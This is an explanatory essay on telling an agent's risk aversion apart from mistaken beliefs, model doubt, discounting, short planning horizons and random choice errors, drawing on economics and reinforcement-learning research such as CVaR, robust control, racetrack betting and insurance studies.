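The tilted belief of 0.36 describes the agent's attitude to small additional bets. If the agent already held the gamble, it would pay about 36 cents for each dollar of a small extra payment due on success. An ordinary pessimist who values the gamble at −$0.046 would have a different belief, putting the chance of success at 0.477, since 2 × 0.477 − 1 = −0.046.

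### Risk measures as worst-case beliefs

Many other descriptions of risk aversion have a similar form. Financial mathematicians call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets four conditions: a position that always pays more is never riskier, adding sure cash lowers the risk by that amount, doubling a position doubles its risk, and the risk of two positions combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. With finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure equals the worst expected loss over some fixed set of probability distributions. The opponent can choose any distribution in the set without penalty.

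Exponential utility fails the doubling condition, because an agent with α = 0.5 becomes much more cautious as the stakes rise. An agent with a coherent risk measure and a pessimist who cares about average money each have the same decision threshold at $10 as at $1. Raising the stakes can therefore distinguish exponential risk aversion from pessimism, but not coherent risk aversion from pessimism.

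The best-known coherent measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst share κ of outcomes. Its set contains every distribution that multiplies the true probability of each outcome by at most 1/κ. With κ = 0.75, the chance of losing the dollar gamble can rise from 0.4 to 0.4/0.75, or 0.533. The worst-case average is then −$0.067, so the agent declines.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended this to Markov decision processes. They consider an adversary that can multiply the transition probabilities at each step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any path doesn't exceed 1/κ. They prove that the expected total cost under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of the total cost under the true probabilities. If κ is 0.25, for example, the adversary can quadruple the chance of one bad transition or double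 the chances of two in succession.

This connects risk aversion to *robust MDPs*, in which an agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set and prepares for the worst of them. An earlier result by Takayuki Osogami links robust MDPs to agents that apply a coherent risk measure again at every step. Because the worst can happen at every step, such an agent is much more cautious than one with Chow and colleagues' budget. In either case, an observer of a cautious policy can't tell whether the agent knows the environment and dislikes risk or is guarding against errors in its model.

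Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, but later work showed that the algorithm is unreliable. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the algorithm assigns a value of 100 to the action it selects, when the true value is 0. The algorithm was meant to solve the problem for all levels of κ at once, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) constructs an MDP where no single policy can be optimal at every initial level. The CVaR of a given policy is still a worst-case expectation, but an observer who used the algorithm to compute a benchmark policy might attribute the algorithm's error to the agent.

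### Doubt about the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent interpret the tilted belief as a sign of doubt. In *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010), a consumer has a best guess about how the economy works but fears that it is wrong, and so acts as if a malevolent alter ego had shifted the probabilities towards bad outcomes. They say that this apparent pessimism is a tool for making decisions that hold up even if the best guess is wrong, and that the consumer need not believe the shifted probabilities.

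Hansen and Sargent consider two models of growth in US consumption. In one, growth in one period barely helps predict growth in the next, while in the other, changes in growth persist for a long time. Data from 1948 to 2009 don't establish which is right. The consumer gives extra weight to whichever model implies less future utility, and so may act as if almost certain that changes in growth persist while knowing that the evidence is inconclusive. Hansen and Sargent note that the economist Thomas Tallarini had interpreted the same mathematics as extra risk aversion.

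Experience can help separate these interpretations. Hansen and Sargent calibrate doubt by asking how often someone with the available data would mistake one model for the other. In the dollar gamble, an agent choosing between a success rate of 0.6 and the tilted rate of 0.36 would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time after 20 attempts, but less than 1 per cent of the time after 100. An agent that has seen hundreds of attempts under unchanged conditions therefore has little reason to doubt the odds. If it still behaves as if α were 0.5, its caution looks more like a dislike of risk.

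### Taking the other side of the bet

Offering the opposite bet distinguishes a fixed wrong belief from both doubt and risk aversion. Suppose the observer reverses the dollar gamble, so that the agent wins a dollar if the task fails and loses one if it succeeds. An agent sure that the chance of success is 0.45 expects to gain $0.10 and accepts, but it will actually lose $0.20 on average.

A risk-averse agent with α = 0.5 and accurate beliefs also refuses the reverse bet, which it values at −$0.42. Its tilted chance of success is 0.36 for the original gamble and 0.80 for the reverse. The tilt always raises the probability of the outcome that is worse for the agent under the option it is considering. The CVaR agent does the same, acting as if the chance of success were 0.47 when it would win on success and 0.80 when it would lose on success.

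Refusing the original gamble and accepting its reverse is strong evidence of a mistaken belief. An agent that knew the odds and preferred more money to less would get higher expected utility from the original than from the reverse, whatever the shape of its utility function. The only other explanations are that the agent chose by accident or that the value it places on money depends on the state.

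Refusing both bets is weaker evidence, since an accurate agent that cares only about average money also refuses the reverse bet. Asking the agent for prices reveals more. The table uses a claim that pays $2 if the task succeeds.

| Agent | Buys the claim below | Sells the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, cares about average money | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Believes the chance is 0.45, cares about average money | $0.90 | $0.90 |
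| Accurate, exponential utility with α = 0.5 | $0.95 | $1.42 |
| Accurate, CVaR with κ = 0.75 | $0.93 | $1.60 |
| Believes the chance is 0.45, α = 0.5 | $0.67 | $1.15 |

A mistaken belief moves both prices in the same direction, while risk aversion or doubt opens a gap between them. A fixed cost of trading also opens a gap, so the observer must rule that out separately. If the agent's own effort determines success, the agent can bet on failure and then fail on purpose. The observer can avoid this by taking bets on an attempt that the agent has finished but not seen marked.

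### Testing the explanations at the racetrack

Researchers studying past choices usually can't offer people the other side of their bets, but they can check whether an explanation that fits simple bets also fits complicated ones. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, did this with records of all 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. Bettors lost about 61 per cent of their stakes on horses with odds of 100/1 or longer, but 5.5 per cent on favourites.

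Bettors might accept worse returns on longshots because they enjoy risk or because they overestimate small chances. Similarly, someone might refuse a gamble because they dislike risk or because they underestimate their chance of winning. Snowberg and Wolfers show that data on bets to win can't separate the two explanations for longshot betting. A utility function can fit the odds perfectly if bettors know the true chances, but so can a curve of misperceived chances if bettors care only about how much money they make on average.

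The explanations imply different odds for an *exacta*, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. If bettors care only about average money and accept odds of 4/1 and 9/1 on two horses, they must think the horses have win chances of 1/5 and 1/10. If the 4/1 horse wins, they should give the 9/1 horse a chance of (1/10)/(1 − 1/5), or 1/8, of coming second. They should therefore give the exacta a chance of 1/40, which means odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the opposite order gives 44/1. These were the average odds in the data. Under the risk-loving explanation, bettors should accept worse odds on exactas, because exactas are riskier than bets on either horse to win.

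Snowberg and Wolfers compared the explanations across exactas, *quinellas* (the first two horses in either order) and *trifectas* (the first three in order).

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misperception | Misperception closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

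The results were similar when they used race results instead of the formula to estimate the chances of coming second. They also used the relative prices of exactas and quinellas to predict which of the top two horses had won. Across 60,288 races, the misperception model's predictions were positively related to the results, and the risk-loving model's were negatively related.

The misperception model fits better than the love-of-risk model, but its errors are still large, and neither fits well at long odds. The test also assumes that bettors judge an exacta in two stages, first the winner and then the runner-up. If they judged the chance of the whole combination directly, misperception would predict the same prices as love of risk. The evidence therefore favours only the two-stage kind of misperception. Snowberg and Wolfers add that the "misperceived" chances could reflect a preference about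 probabilities rather than a false belief.

### Separating belief from curvature in insurance

Insurance choices allow a similar test. The household in the earlier example would pay 1,500 for full cover against a loss of 10,000. If it cares only about average money and overestimates the risk, it will pay exactly half as much, 750, for a policy that covers half the loss. If it knows the odds and has exponential utility, it will pay about 1,070, because removing the first half of a large risk is worth more than removing the rest.

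Studies that assume households know their own risk must attribute all of the households' caution to utility. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav made this assumption in a study of Israeli car insurance, which Barseghyan and colleagues review. The mean estimate of absolute risk aversion was about 260 times the median, because the model could explain the choices of the roughly 18 per cent of households that took a low deductible only if they were extremely risk-averse.

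In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) let the weight on a loss differ from its probability. They studied 4,170 US households that had each chosen one deductible for home insurance and two for car insurance. They estimated the households' chances of making a claim from a larger set of customer records, then found the utility function and weights that best explained the choices. The utility function had some curvature, but most of the households' caution came from giving too much weight to small chances of a claim.

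Three of the researchers later analysed the same households with fewer assumptions. Their central estimates imply that households treat a 2 per cent chance of a claim as if it were 11 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance as if it were 25 per cent. Weights of this kind could explain the choices of 70 to 80 per cent of households without any curvature in the utility function, while curvature with accurate weights could explain fewer than 40 per cent.

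These weights need not be beliefs, because a household might know that its risk is 2 per cent and still give the loss extra weight. Loss aversion can have the same effect. In an online experiment, Barseghyan, Ted O'Donoghue and Lin Xu told people the claim probabilities before they chose between similar policies. The participants overweighted the probabilities more than the insurance customers had. Ignorance of the odds is therefore unlikely to explain all of the customers' caution, although participants may have distrusted or ignored the figures.

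Choices with more than two possible outcomes can help distinguish mistaken beliefs from probability weighting. If a weight is a belief about how likely an event is, it should stay the same when the observer changes how bad the event is. In the main theory of probability weighting, the weight can change if the event moves up or down the ranking from worst to best.

Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, measured mistaken beliefs more directly. They combined records of health plan choices and medical claims with a survey of what consumers knew about their plans and how much hassle they expected. Adding these survey measures substantially reduced the estimated risk aversion. This could happen if some people choose a generous plan because they misunderstand the cheaper one, since without the survey their confusion would look like a desire for protection.

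The Incidental Economist's *Health insurance for 'humans'* quotes the estimate from the model that omits the survey measures, a mean risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0016 per dollar. A consumer with that coefficient would accept a coin flip to win $1,000 only if the possible loss were below about $370. Omitting the survey measures also affects policy analysis. When Handel and Kolstad simulated a different menu of plans, the omission more than doubled the estimated harm from exposing people to risk. They caution that the size and direction of this effect are specific to their setting.

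### Asking agents what they believe

Researchers can also ask people for probabilities, such as the percentage chance that they will make a car insurance claim in the next year. Barseghyan and colleagues consider this promising because people are willing to answer in numbers, their answers about their own lives are usually consistent with one another, and the answers vary with personal characteristics in much the same way as actual outcomes do. An observer who takes the reported probabilities as the agent's beliefs can estimate utility from choices without assuming that the agent knows the true odds.

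However, nobody can check directly that people hold the beliefs they report. Paying for accuracy gives them a reason to answer carefully, but it also makes the report another gamble. Suppose an agent reports a chance of r and receives $10 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the task succeeds and $10 × (1 − r²) if it fails. An agent that maximises expected money does best by reporting its true belief. But an agent with α = 0.5 that believes the chance is 0.6 does best by reporting about 0.53, which brings the two payments closer together, so its report again depends on its utility function as well as its belief. A common remedy is to pay in lottery tickets for a single prize, because an expected-utility maximiser then wants the greatest chance of winning, however risk-averse it is.

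An agent may honestly report one belief but act on another. Charles Wolf and Larry Pohlman studied a dealer in US government securities in 1976, using his own forecasts of returns to interpret his bids in 28 auctions. By this measure, he was about four times as risk-averse in the auctions as in hypothetical gambles. They concluded that risk aversion may depend on the context. But he may have bid on a more pessimistic forecast than the one he reported, in which case the method would have counted the difference as risk aversion. The same objection applies to the confidence that language models report.

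An observer can test the objection by checking whether the agent's reports predict its choices. If the agent reports 0.45 and also buys and sells the $2 claim at about $0.90, the report and the prices support each other. If it reports 0.6 but buys only below $0.95 and sells only above $1.42, a fixed pessimistic belief can't explain its prices. The agent could still be risk-averse or doubtful, because the doubtful agent that Hansen and Sargent describe would honestly report its best guess of 0.6 but guard against being wrong when it trades.

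## Risk aversion and discounting

Many risky choices put a certain cost first and an uncertain gain later, so an agent may refuse them because it dislikes the risk or because it dislikes the wait. The dollar gamble has this shape, and varying its odds cannot separate the two explanations. An impatient agent's decision threshold is 1/(2δ), which equals the risk-averse agent's if

δ = (1 + exp(−α))/2

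An agent with α = 0.5, for example, has the same threshold as one with δ = 0.80.

The resemblance depends on the order of the payments. Suppose the agent instead receives $1 now and pays $2 later if the task fails. The net payoffs and odds are the same as before, so an agent with α = 0.5 that doesn't mind waiting still declines at a 0.6 chance of success. The impatient agent now accepts, because it discounts only the possible loss. It values the offer at 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 2, or $0.36, and would accept at any chance of success above 0.375. An observer who saw only this second offer might conclude that the impatient agent enjoys risk.

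### A constant chance that the process ends

An agent can also discount the future because it may not be there to collect. Suppose a process continues from each period to the next with probability s, and pays nothing once it has ended. A reward r_t due in t periods then arrives with probability sᵗ, so its expected discounted value is

δᵗ × sᵗ × r_t = (δs)ᵗ × r_t

An agent with discount factor δ that faces this risk therefore behaves exactly like an agent with discount factor δs that faces none. Suppose a perfectly patient agent sees a one-in-five chance that the dollar gamble will collapse before it pays out. It will refuse the gamble, as will an agent with δ = 0.8 that sees no such risk, because both multiply the payoff by 0.8.

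If the chance that the process ends varies over time, the discount rate varies too. Suppose an agent knows that the process ends at a constant rate but doesn't know the rate, and its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k. In continuous time, the expected chance that the process lasts another d periods is then 1/(1 + kd). Evans and colleagues used this hyperbolic formula for the agent that set out for the café and ate doughnuts. Unlike that agent, an agent that is only unsure of the rate does not abandon its plans, because it lowers its estimate of the rate as the process continues and so becomes more patient.

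The equivalence also requires the agent to value each period separately and add up the results. An agent treats a delay and a risk of collapse differently if it applies a concave utility function to its discounted total, as the experts in Lazzati and Metelli's model do to their undiscounted totals. With α = 0.5, an agent that discounts by 20 per cent and is sure to be paid would give up $1 today for $1.25 next period. If it doesn't discount but sees a 20 per cent chance of receiving nothing, it would need about $1.35.

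### A cautious saver and a patient one

Risk aversion looks like impatience in the dollar gamble but like patience in a saving problem. The best-known equivalence between risk aversion and patience comes from Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*. They study a consumer with an unpredictable income who can save at a fixed gross return R. The problem is *linear-quadratic*, meaning that its budget is linear and its utility quadratic. In the simplest version, utility in each period is −(c − b)², where c is consumption and b is a level so high that the consumer would want nothing more. The shortfall μ = b − c measures how much the consumer would value a little more consumption.

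An ordinary consumer saves until a unit consumed today is worth as much as R units tomorrow, after discounting:

μ_t = δR E[μ_{t+1}]

If δR = 1, the consumer expects the shortfall to stay the same. It changes only with news about income, in random steps with standard deviation η.

The cautious consumer has a risk-sensitivity parameter σ below zero, and a more negative σ means more caution. As with the exponential utility function, the same mathematics describes either an extra dislike of risk or a fear that the income model is wrong, and the consumer plans as if an opponent were making bad outcomes more likely. Here the opponent shifts the mean of the next shock by v standard deviations and incurs a penalty of −v²/σ.

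To find the discount factor δ̂ at which this consumer makes the same choices as the ordinary one, write the value of being at shortfall μ as Pμ² plus a constant, with P negative. The opponent minimises −v²/σ + P(μ + ηv)², and at the minimum the consumer plans for an average shortfall next period of ζμ, where

ζ = 1/(1 − ση²P)

Both σ and P are negative, so ζ is above 1, and the cautious consumer plans for leaner times than the trusted model predicts. Substituting the minimum back into the consumer's problem gives P = −1 + δ̂ζP. The saving condition for this consumer is μ_t = δ̂Rζμ_t, so the two consumers make the same choices only if δ̂ζ = 1/R, which equals δ. It follows that P = −1/(1 − δ), and therefore

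δ̂ = δ/ζ = δ(1 + ση²/(1 − δ))

Since σ is negative, δ̂ is lower than δ. Caution increases saving and impatience reduces it, so the cautious consumer must be less patient than the other for both to save the same amount.

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* gives an example with δ = 0.95 and η² of about 0.023. A cautious consumer with σ = −0.05 then needs a discount factor of 0.928 to behave like the ordinary one. The offset fails if σ falls below −(1 − δ)²/η², or about −0.11 here, because the opponent can then make the consumer's prospects unboundedly bad and the problem has no solution.

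Short summaries of the result are easy to mistake for its opposite. QuantEcon introduces it by calling a concern for robustness equivalent to an increase in impatience, but it is the cautious consumer who has the lower discount factor, which cancels the extra saving caused by caution. The lecture also includes the opposite comparison, in which the cautious consumer keeps the discount factor of 0.95 and an ordinary consumer imitates it. By the lecture's formula, the ordinary consumer then needs a discount factor of about 0.967 for σ = −0.05 and the same η². An observer who ignored caution would thus overestimate the cautious consumer's patience, whereas one who ignored risk aversion in the dollar gamble would underestimate the agent's patience. The errors differ because the cautious agent keeps more wealth in safe form by postponing consumption in the saving problem, but by refusing an investment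 in the gamble.

Watching more consumers does not help separate caution from patience. QuantEcon's *LQ Consumption Smoothing* describes an economy whose members differ in both, with each pair of values satisfying the formula. They all follow the same saving rule, and the interest rate is the same as if none of them were cautious. A change in the variance of income shocks would help, because the formula contains η². If the variance doubled, the matching discount factor for σ = −0.05 would fall to about 0.907. A cautious consumer with a discount factor of 0.928 would then start to save more than the ordinary one, whose saving rule does not depend on the variance.

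### Why asset prices break the tie

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini fitted a version of the model with consumption habits to US consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) explains that the likelihood has a ridge, a line of (δ, σ) pairs that fit these data equally well. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini therefore estimated the other parameters from the consumption and investment data and used asset prices to choose a point on the ridge.

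The price of a safe bond would not tell the pairs apart, because a consumer on the ridge values a certain unit next period at δ̂ζ, which is 1/R for every pair. The prices of risky assets would, because the cautious consumer gives extra weight to the outcomes that its opponent would make more likely. It pays less for an asset that does badly in those outcomes, and so demands an extra return that an impatient consumer who trusts the model does not. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* shows that this adds approximately v to the *market price of risk*, the largest extra return per unit of risk that the market offers. If the consumer guards against a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in the shocks, the market price of risk rises by about 0.1.

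This distinguishes risk aversion from discounting only if the model of asset prices is correct. If trading costs or borrowing limits also raise the returns on risky assets, an observer who leaves them out will mistake their effect for risk aversion.

### Why choices alone do not identify patience

The saving problem had a known utility function. Economists who study repeated choices between a few options, such as whether to replace an engine or which crop to plant, usually have to estimate the reward from each option as well as the discount factor. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices then do not identify the discount factor, because for any value from 0 up to 1, some set of rewards fits the data perfectly.

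A small example shows why. With logit choice noise of a standard size, the logarithm of the odds that an agent accepts an option equals the option's advantage in value. Suppose this number is 1.0, and accepting raises the agent's expected future value by 2. The immediate reward u must satisfy

u + 2δ = 1.0

The observed behaviour is consistent with a patient agent (δ = 0.9) that finds the option unpleasant now (u = −0.8), an agent with δ = 0.5 that is indifferent to it now, or an agent with δ = 0 that enjoys it now.

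A common remedy is to find something that changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018) examine this remedy, which they call an *exclusion restriction*, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Studies have used the expected quality of future games for a console and the expected resale price of a textbook. In the example, suppose there is a second situation where accepting raises future value by 3 rather than 2, u is unchanged, and the log odds are 1.9. Subtracting one equation from the other gives δ = 0.9.

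Economists often assumed that one such restriction would always settle the matter, but Abbring and Daljord prove that it may leave several discount factors standing. Future value itself depends on δ, because it includes rewards that lie further ahead. Suppose the second situation raises the reward from accepting by 2.8 one period later and lowers it by 2 in the period after that, and the log odds rise by 0.9. Then

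2.8δ − 2δ² = 0.9

Both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 solve this. An impatient agent gives little weight to the later loss, while a patient one gives more weight to both the gain and the loss. The number of solutions is finite if we exclude discount factors close to 1, and a second restriction can rule out the false ones. We need more data for agents that give extra weight to the present, because they have two discount parameters. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), at least two restrictions are necessary for such agents.

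Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable, because without them it can fit any pattern of choices. Under the restrictions, some patterns have no solution for δ, and an observer who finds such a pattern learns that an assumption is false.

Economic theory can narrow the range of possible discount factors even when no excluded variable is available. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume, for example, that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. They applied this assumption to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, and found a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 for fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. Most studies fix the discount factor in advance, between 0.9 and 0.99. Doing so here would have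 attributed some of these farmers' apparent impatience to the payoffs of the crops.

Even the lower range may not reflect a preference for early rewards. The method assumes that the farmers' expectations are correct and that their planning horizon is infinite. A patient tenant with a 20 per cent chance each year of losing the field would make the same choices as an owner with a discount factor of 0.8.

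### Measuring risk attitude and patience together

In experiments, researchers can offer guaranteed payments at different dates, which removes the stated risk but not the curvature of utility. If utility is concave, it rises less than proportionally with the size of the payment, so people ask for more money to wait than they would if utility were linear. An observer who assumes linear utility will attribute the extra money to impatience.

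Ferecatu and Önçüler (2016), in *Heterogeneous risk and time preferences*, separated risk aversion from discounting in 87 business-school students. The students chose between a lottery paying €200 or €160 and one paying €385 or €10, at varying odds, and between €300 in one month and larger sums later. All the payments were hypothetical. The lottery choices indicate the curvature of utility, and given that curvature, the choices between dated payments indicate the discount rate. The average student had a utility function close to x^0.485 and a discount rate of 12 per cent a year. Someone with these values would need about €379 in a year to give up €300 now, because (379/300)^0.485 is 1.12. An observer who assumed linear utility would put that person's discount rate at 26 per cent.

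The method comes from a 2008 study of Danish adults by Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström. Ferecatu and Önçüler report that the study's average discount rate was 10.1 per cent, well below earlier estimates that had assumed linear utility. In 2012, James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger asked students to divide a budget between two dates and found an average rate of 30 per cent. Differences between the samples may account for some of the gap, but curvature is also estimated from different behaviour in the two studies. The Danish method uses people's choices about risk. The budget method uses how evenly people spread guaranteed payments over time, since a person with linear utility would put the whole budget on whichever date offered the better deal. If people dislike risk more than they dislike uneven payments, the Danish method corrects too much for curvature.

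The correction also depends on people's beliefs. In their work on entrepreneurs, Andersen and colleagues allow for the possibility that people avoid lotteries because they give too little weight to the best outcome, rather than because their utility is concave. This underweighting would not affect how they value a payment that is certain to arrive. If it were the only reason the person who wanted €379 avoided lotteries, the correct discount rate would be 26 per cent after all.

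An error in one estimate also carries over to the other. If an observer overestimates a person's risk aversion, the correction is too strong and the person looks more patient than they are. This could produce a false link between risk aversion and patience. Ferecatu and Önçüler found that risk-averse students were more patient, while the Danish study found a small relationship in the opposite direction.

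### Risk on one date and risk spread over time

These estimates usually assume that people evaluate each date separately and add up the results. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*. Suppose a person has an even chance of receiving $10 or $100 this year, and an even chance of receiving $10 or $100 next year. Under one arrangement, a good year always comes with a bad one, so the total is $110. Under the other, both years are good or both are bad, so the total is $200 or $20. The risk on each date is the same under both arrangements, so someone who adds up separate utilities is indifferent between them, however much they dislike risk on a single date. Someone who prefers the first arrangement is *correlation-averse*.

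In 2009, Andersen and colleagues ran experiments with a representative sample of adults across Denmark. They found that people were correlation-averse, and that this contributed significantly to the premium people wanted for taking risks over time. The researchers model this aversion by applying a second concave function to the discounted sum of utilities. To estimate that function's curvature, an observer needs to see choices between lotteries over whole sequences of payments, as well as choices between lotteries on one date and choices between dates.

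The same issue arose in a dispute over another of Andreoni and Sprenger's 2012 experiments, in which each of the two payments could independently fail to arrive. If both are equally likely to fail, a person who adds up discounted expected utilities should divide the budget as if both were certain. People divided it more evenly than that, and Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people use one utility function for certain payments and another for risky ones. The economist Stephen Cheung replied in 2015 that people may have been spreading their money to avoid ending up with nothing. When a single lottery decided both payments, so that spreading gave no protection, the difference from the choices made under certainty shrank but did not disappear.

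### Short planning horizons

An agent that cares about the distant future may still ignore it because it plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose an agent can take $1 now or start a project that pays $3 after three steps. If it looks only two steps ahead, the project appears to pay nothing, so it takes the dollar. An agent with no planning limit would also take the dollar if its discount factor were below about 0.69, since 3 × 0.69³ is just under 1.

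Changing the size and date of the payment distinguishes a short-sighted agent from an impatient one. If the project paid $1,000, an impatient agent with δ = 0.69 would accept it, but the short-sighted agent would still refuse. The short-sighted agent would give up $1 now for $1.10 in two steps, which the impatient agent would not do. Short-sightedness can also look like a taste for risk. When a short-sighted agent receives $1 now but must pay $2 beyond its horizon if the task fails, it accepts however likely failure is.

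A short horizon can be better when the agent's model of the environment is inaccurate, because long plans depend on that model. Suppose the agent can take $1 now or follow one of 20 long routes, each of which may end in a $10 prize. The chance of the prize is 0.15 on one route and 0.05 on the others, so the best route is worth $1.50 on average and the rest $0.50. If the agent knows the odds, it earns an average of $1.50 by planning to the end. Now suppose it has instead tried each route once and assumes that each will always give the same result. It will usually have found at least one route that paid and will follow it, but that route will probably be one of the 19 worse ones. On average it earns about $0.76, less than an agent that looks one step ahead and takes the dollar.

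Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis proved a general version of this in 2015 for agents that estimate a model of their environment from limited data. Their agent plans with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate its results. Their upper limit on the resulting loss has two parts. As the planning discount factor falls, the first part grows because the agent gives too little weight to later rewards, and the second shrinks because fewer policies could look optimal, so errors in the model are less likely to make a bad one look best. More data reduces only the second part, so the best planning horizon lengthens as the model improves.

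An observer who infers a discount factor from such an agent's choices therefore recovers the one it plans with, which may be lower than the one that describes its preferences. In the example, an agent that takes the dollar might be risk-averse, impatient, or patient but wary of a model built on 20 trials. If it switches to the best route once hundreds of trials have made the odds clear, impatience was not the reason it took the dollar.

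## Risk aversion, choice errors and limited computation

An agent with a short planning horizon errs in a predictable direction. Even purely random errors can look like a risk preference, because they don't cancel out over many choices if the agent has more chances to err towards safety than towards risk, or the reverse.

### Random errors in a choice list

Economists often measure risk aversion with a *choice list*, a table in which each row offers a safer option and a riskier one. The riskier option improves from row to row, so a person who makes no errors takes the safer option at first and then switches to the riskier one. People who choose the safer option in more rows appear more risk-averse.

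Suppose a list has ten rows and a risk-neutral person should make four safe choices. If they have a 20 per cent chance of picking the wrong option in each row, the expected number of safe choices is

4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.4

On average, this person wrongly takes the risky option 0.8 times in the first four rows and wrongly takes the safe one 1.2 times in the other six. An observer who ignores errors will conclude the person is slightly risk-averse. In a list where the correct number of safe choices is six, the same error rate gives an average of 5.6 safe choices (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2), so the same person appears risk-seeking.

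More generally, someone who should make k safe choices in n rows, but errs with probability ε in each, makes k + ε(n − 2k) on average. Errors therefore pull the average count towards the middle of the list. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias, because it affects the average. The bias can also make two groups with the same risk preferences but different error rates appear to differ in risk aversion.

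### Cognitive ability and risk aversion

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, found that German adults with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse and more impatient. In the risk experiment, 452 people chose between a lottery, with an even chance of €300 or nothing, and a sure amount that rose over 20 rows from €0 to €190. The researchers measured ability with two timed tests, matching symbols to digits and naming animals. Their 2009 working paper reports a correlation of −0.233 between ability and risk aversion. People who scored one standard deviation higher kept choosing the lottery for about 1.25 more rows. The link remained after the researchers controlled for education, income and other characteristics.

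Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, tested whether less able people look more risk-averse only because they make more errors. They gave a large sample of Danish adults two ten-row lists of choices, which a 2013 working paper by Andersson and colleagues describes in detail. Each row offered a safer and a riskier option, both decided by a coin toss. In the first list, the safer option paid 30 or 50 kroner, and the riskier option paid 5 kroner or an amount that rose from 60 to 220 down the list. A risk-neutral person should choose the safer option twice in this list and five times in the second, which had different payoffs.

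Most people are moderately risk-averse, so errors should bias the two lists in opposite directions. For example, someone whose utility from x kroner is x^0.7 should make three safe choices in the first list and seven in the second. With a 20 per cent error rate, they average 3.8 and 6.2 safe choices.

The participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 visual puzzles, which measured their ability. More able people tended to make fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.073) but more in the second (0.114). Among the 905 people with usable choices in both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and 0.084. A stable link between ability and risk preference can't explain this reversal, since these were the same people with the same test scores.

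Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model to the choices. When they let ability affect only risk aversion, more able people appeared less risk-averse. When they let it affect the amount of error too, that link disappeared, and more able people made fewer errors. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to random choice rather than to risk preference. If less able people tended to switch near the middle of any list, that would produce a similar reversal, but the habit would not be a risk preference either.

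It is less clear how much of the German result comes from errors. The median German participant valued the lottery at €80. Errors that spread people's switching points evenly over the list would pull the average towards €95, making someone with a true value of €80 look less risk-averse. But the interview procedure may have made people look more risk-averse. Interviewers went through the rows in order and, when someone first took the sure amount, asked whether that person would also take every larger amount. Everyone said yes. Under this procedure, a risk-neutral person with a 2 per cent chance of error in each row has a 26 per cent chance of switching too early and less than a 2 per cent chance of switching too late.

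The German list also compared a lottery with a sure amount. Sure amounts are easier to evaluate, and Andersson and colleagues point out that less able people may choose them for that reason. The Danish lists avoided this problem because both options were lotteries.

People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares, and the right policy depends on why. Financial education or clearer products might help them if they are making errors, but not if they simply dislike risk.

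### Error models that reverse risk aversion

An observer can estimate errors and risk aversion together, but a poor model of errors creates its own bias. The usual model applies the logit rule to expected utility. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that this rule can predict that a more risk-averse agent will take the riskier option more often.

In their example, a gamble pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, and the alternative is $5 for certain. Utility is

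u(m) = m^(1−ω)/(1 − ω)

where m is the payment and ω is the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, with u(m) = log m when ω = 1. The agent prefers the gamble if ω is below about 0.19. The table shows how often it takes the gamble under the logit rule with λ = 1, and under the alternative that Apesteguia and Ballester recommend.

| ω | Gamble's expected utility minus utility of $5 | Takes the gamble, random error in utility | Takes the gamble, random variation in ω |
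|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | 36% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% | 1% |

Under the logit rule, the chance of taking the gamble falls until ω reaches 0.75 and then rises. This happens because a larger ω flattens the utility function above $1, which shrinks all the differences in utility. The logit rule treats a small difference as near-indifference, even though an agent with ω = 5 would give up nearly all of the gamble's expected value to avoid the risk.

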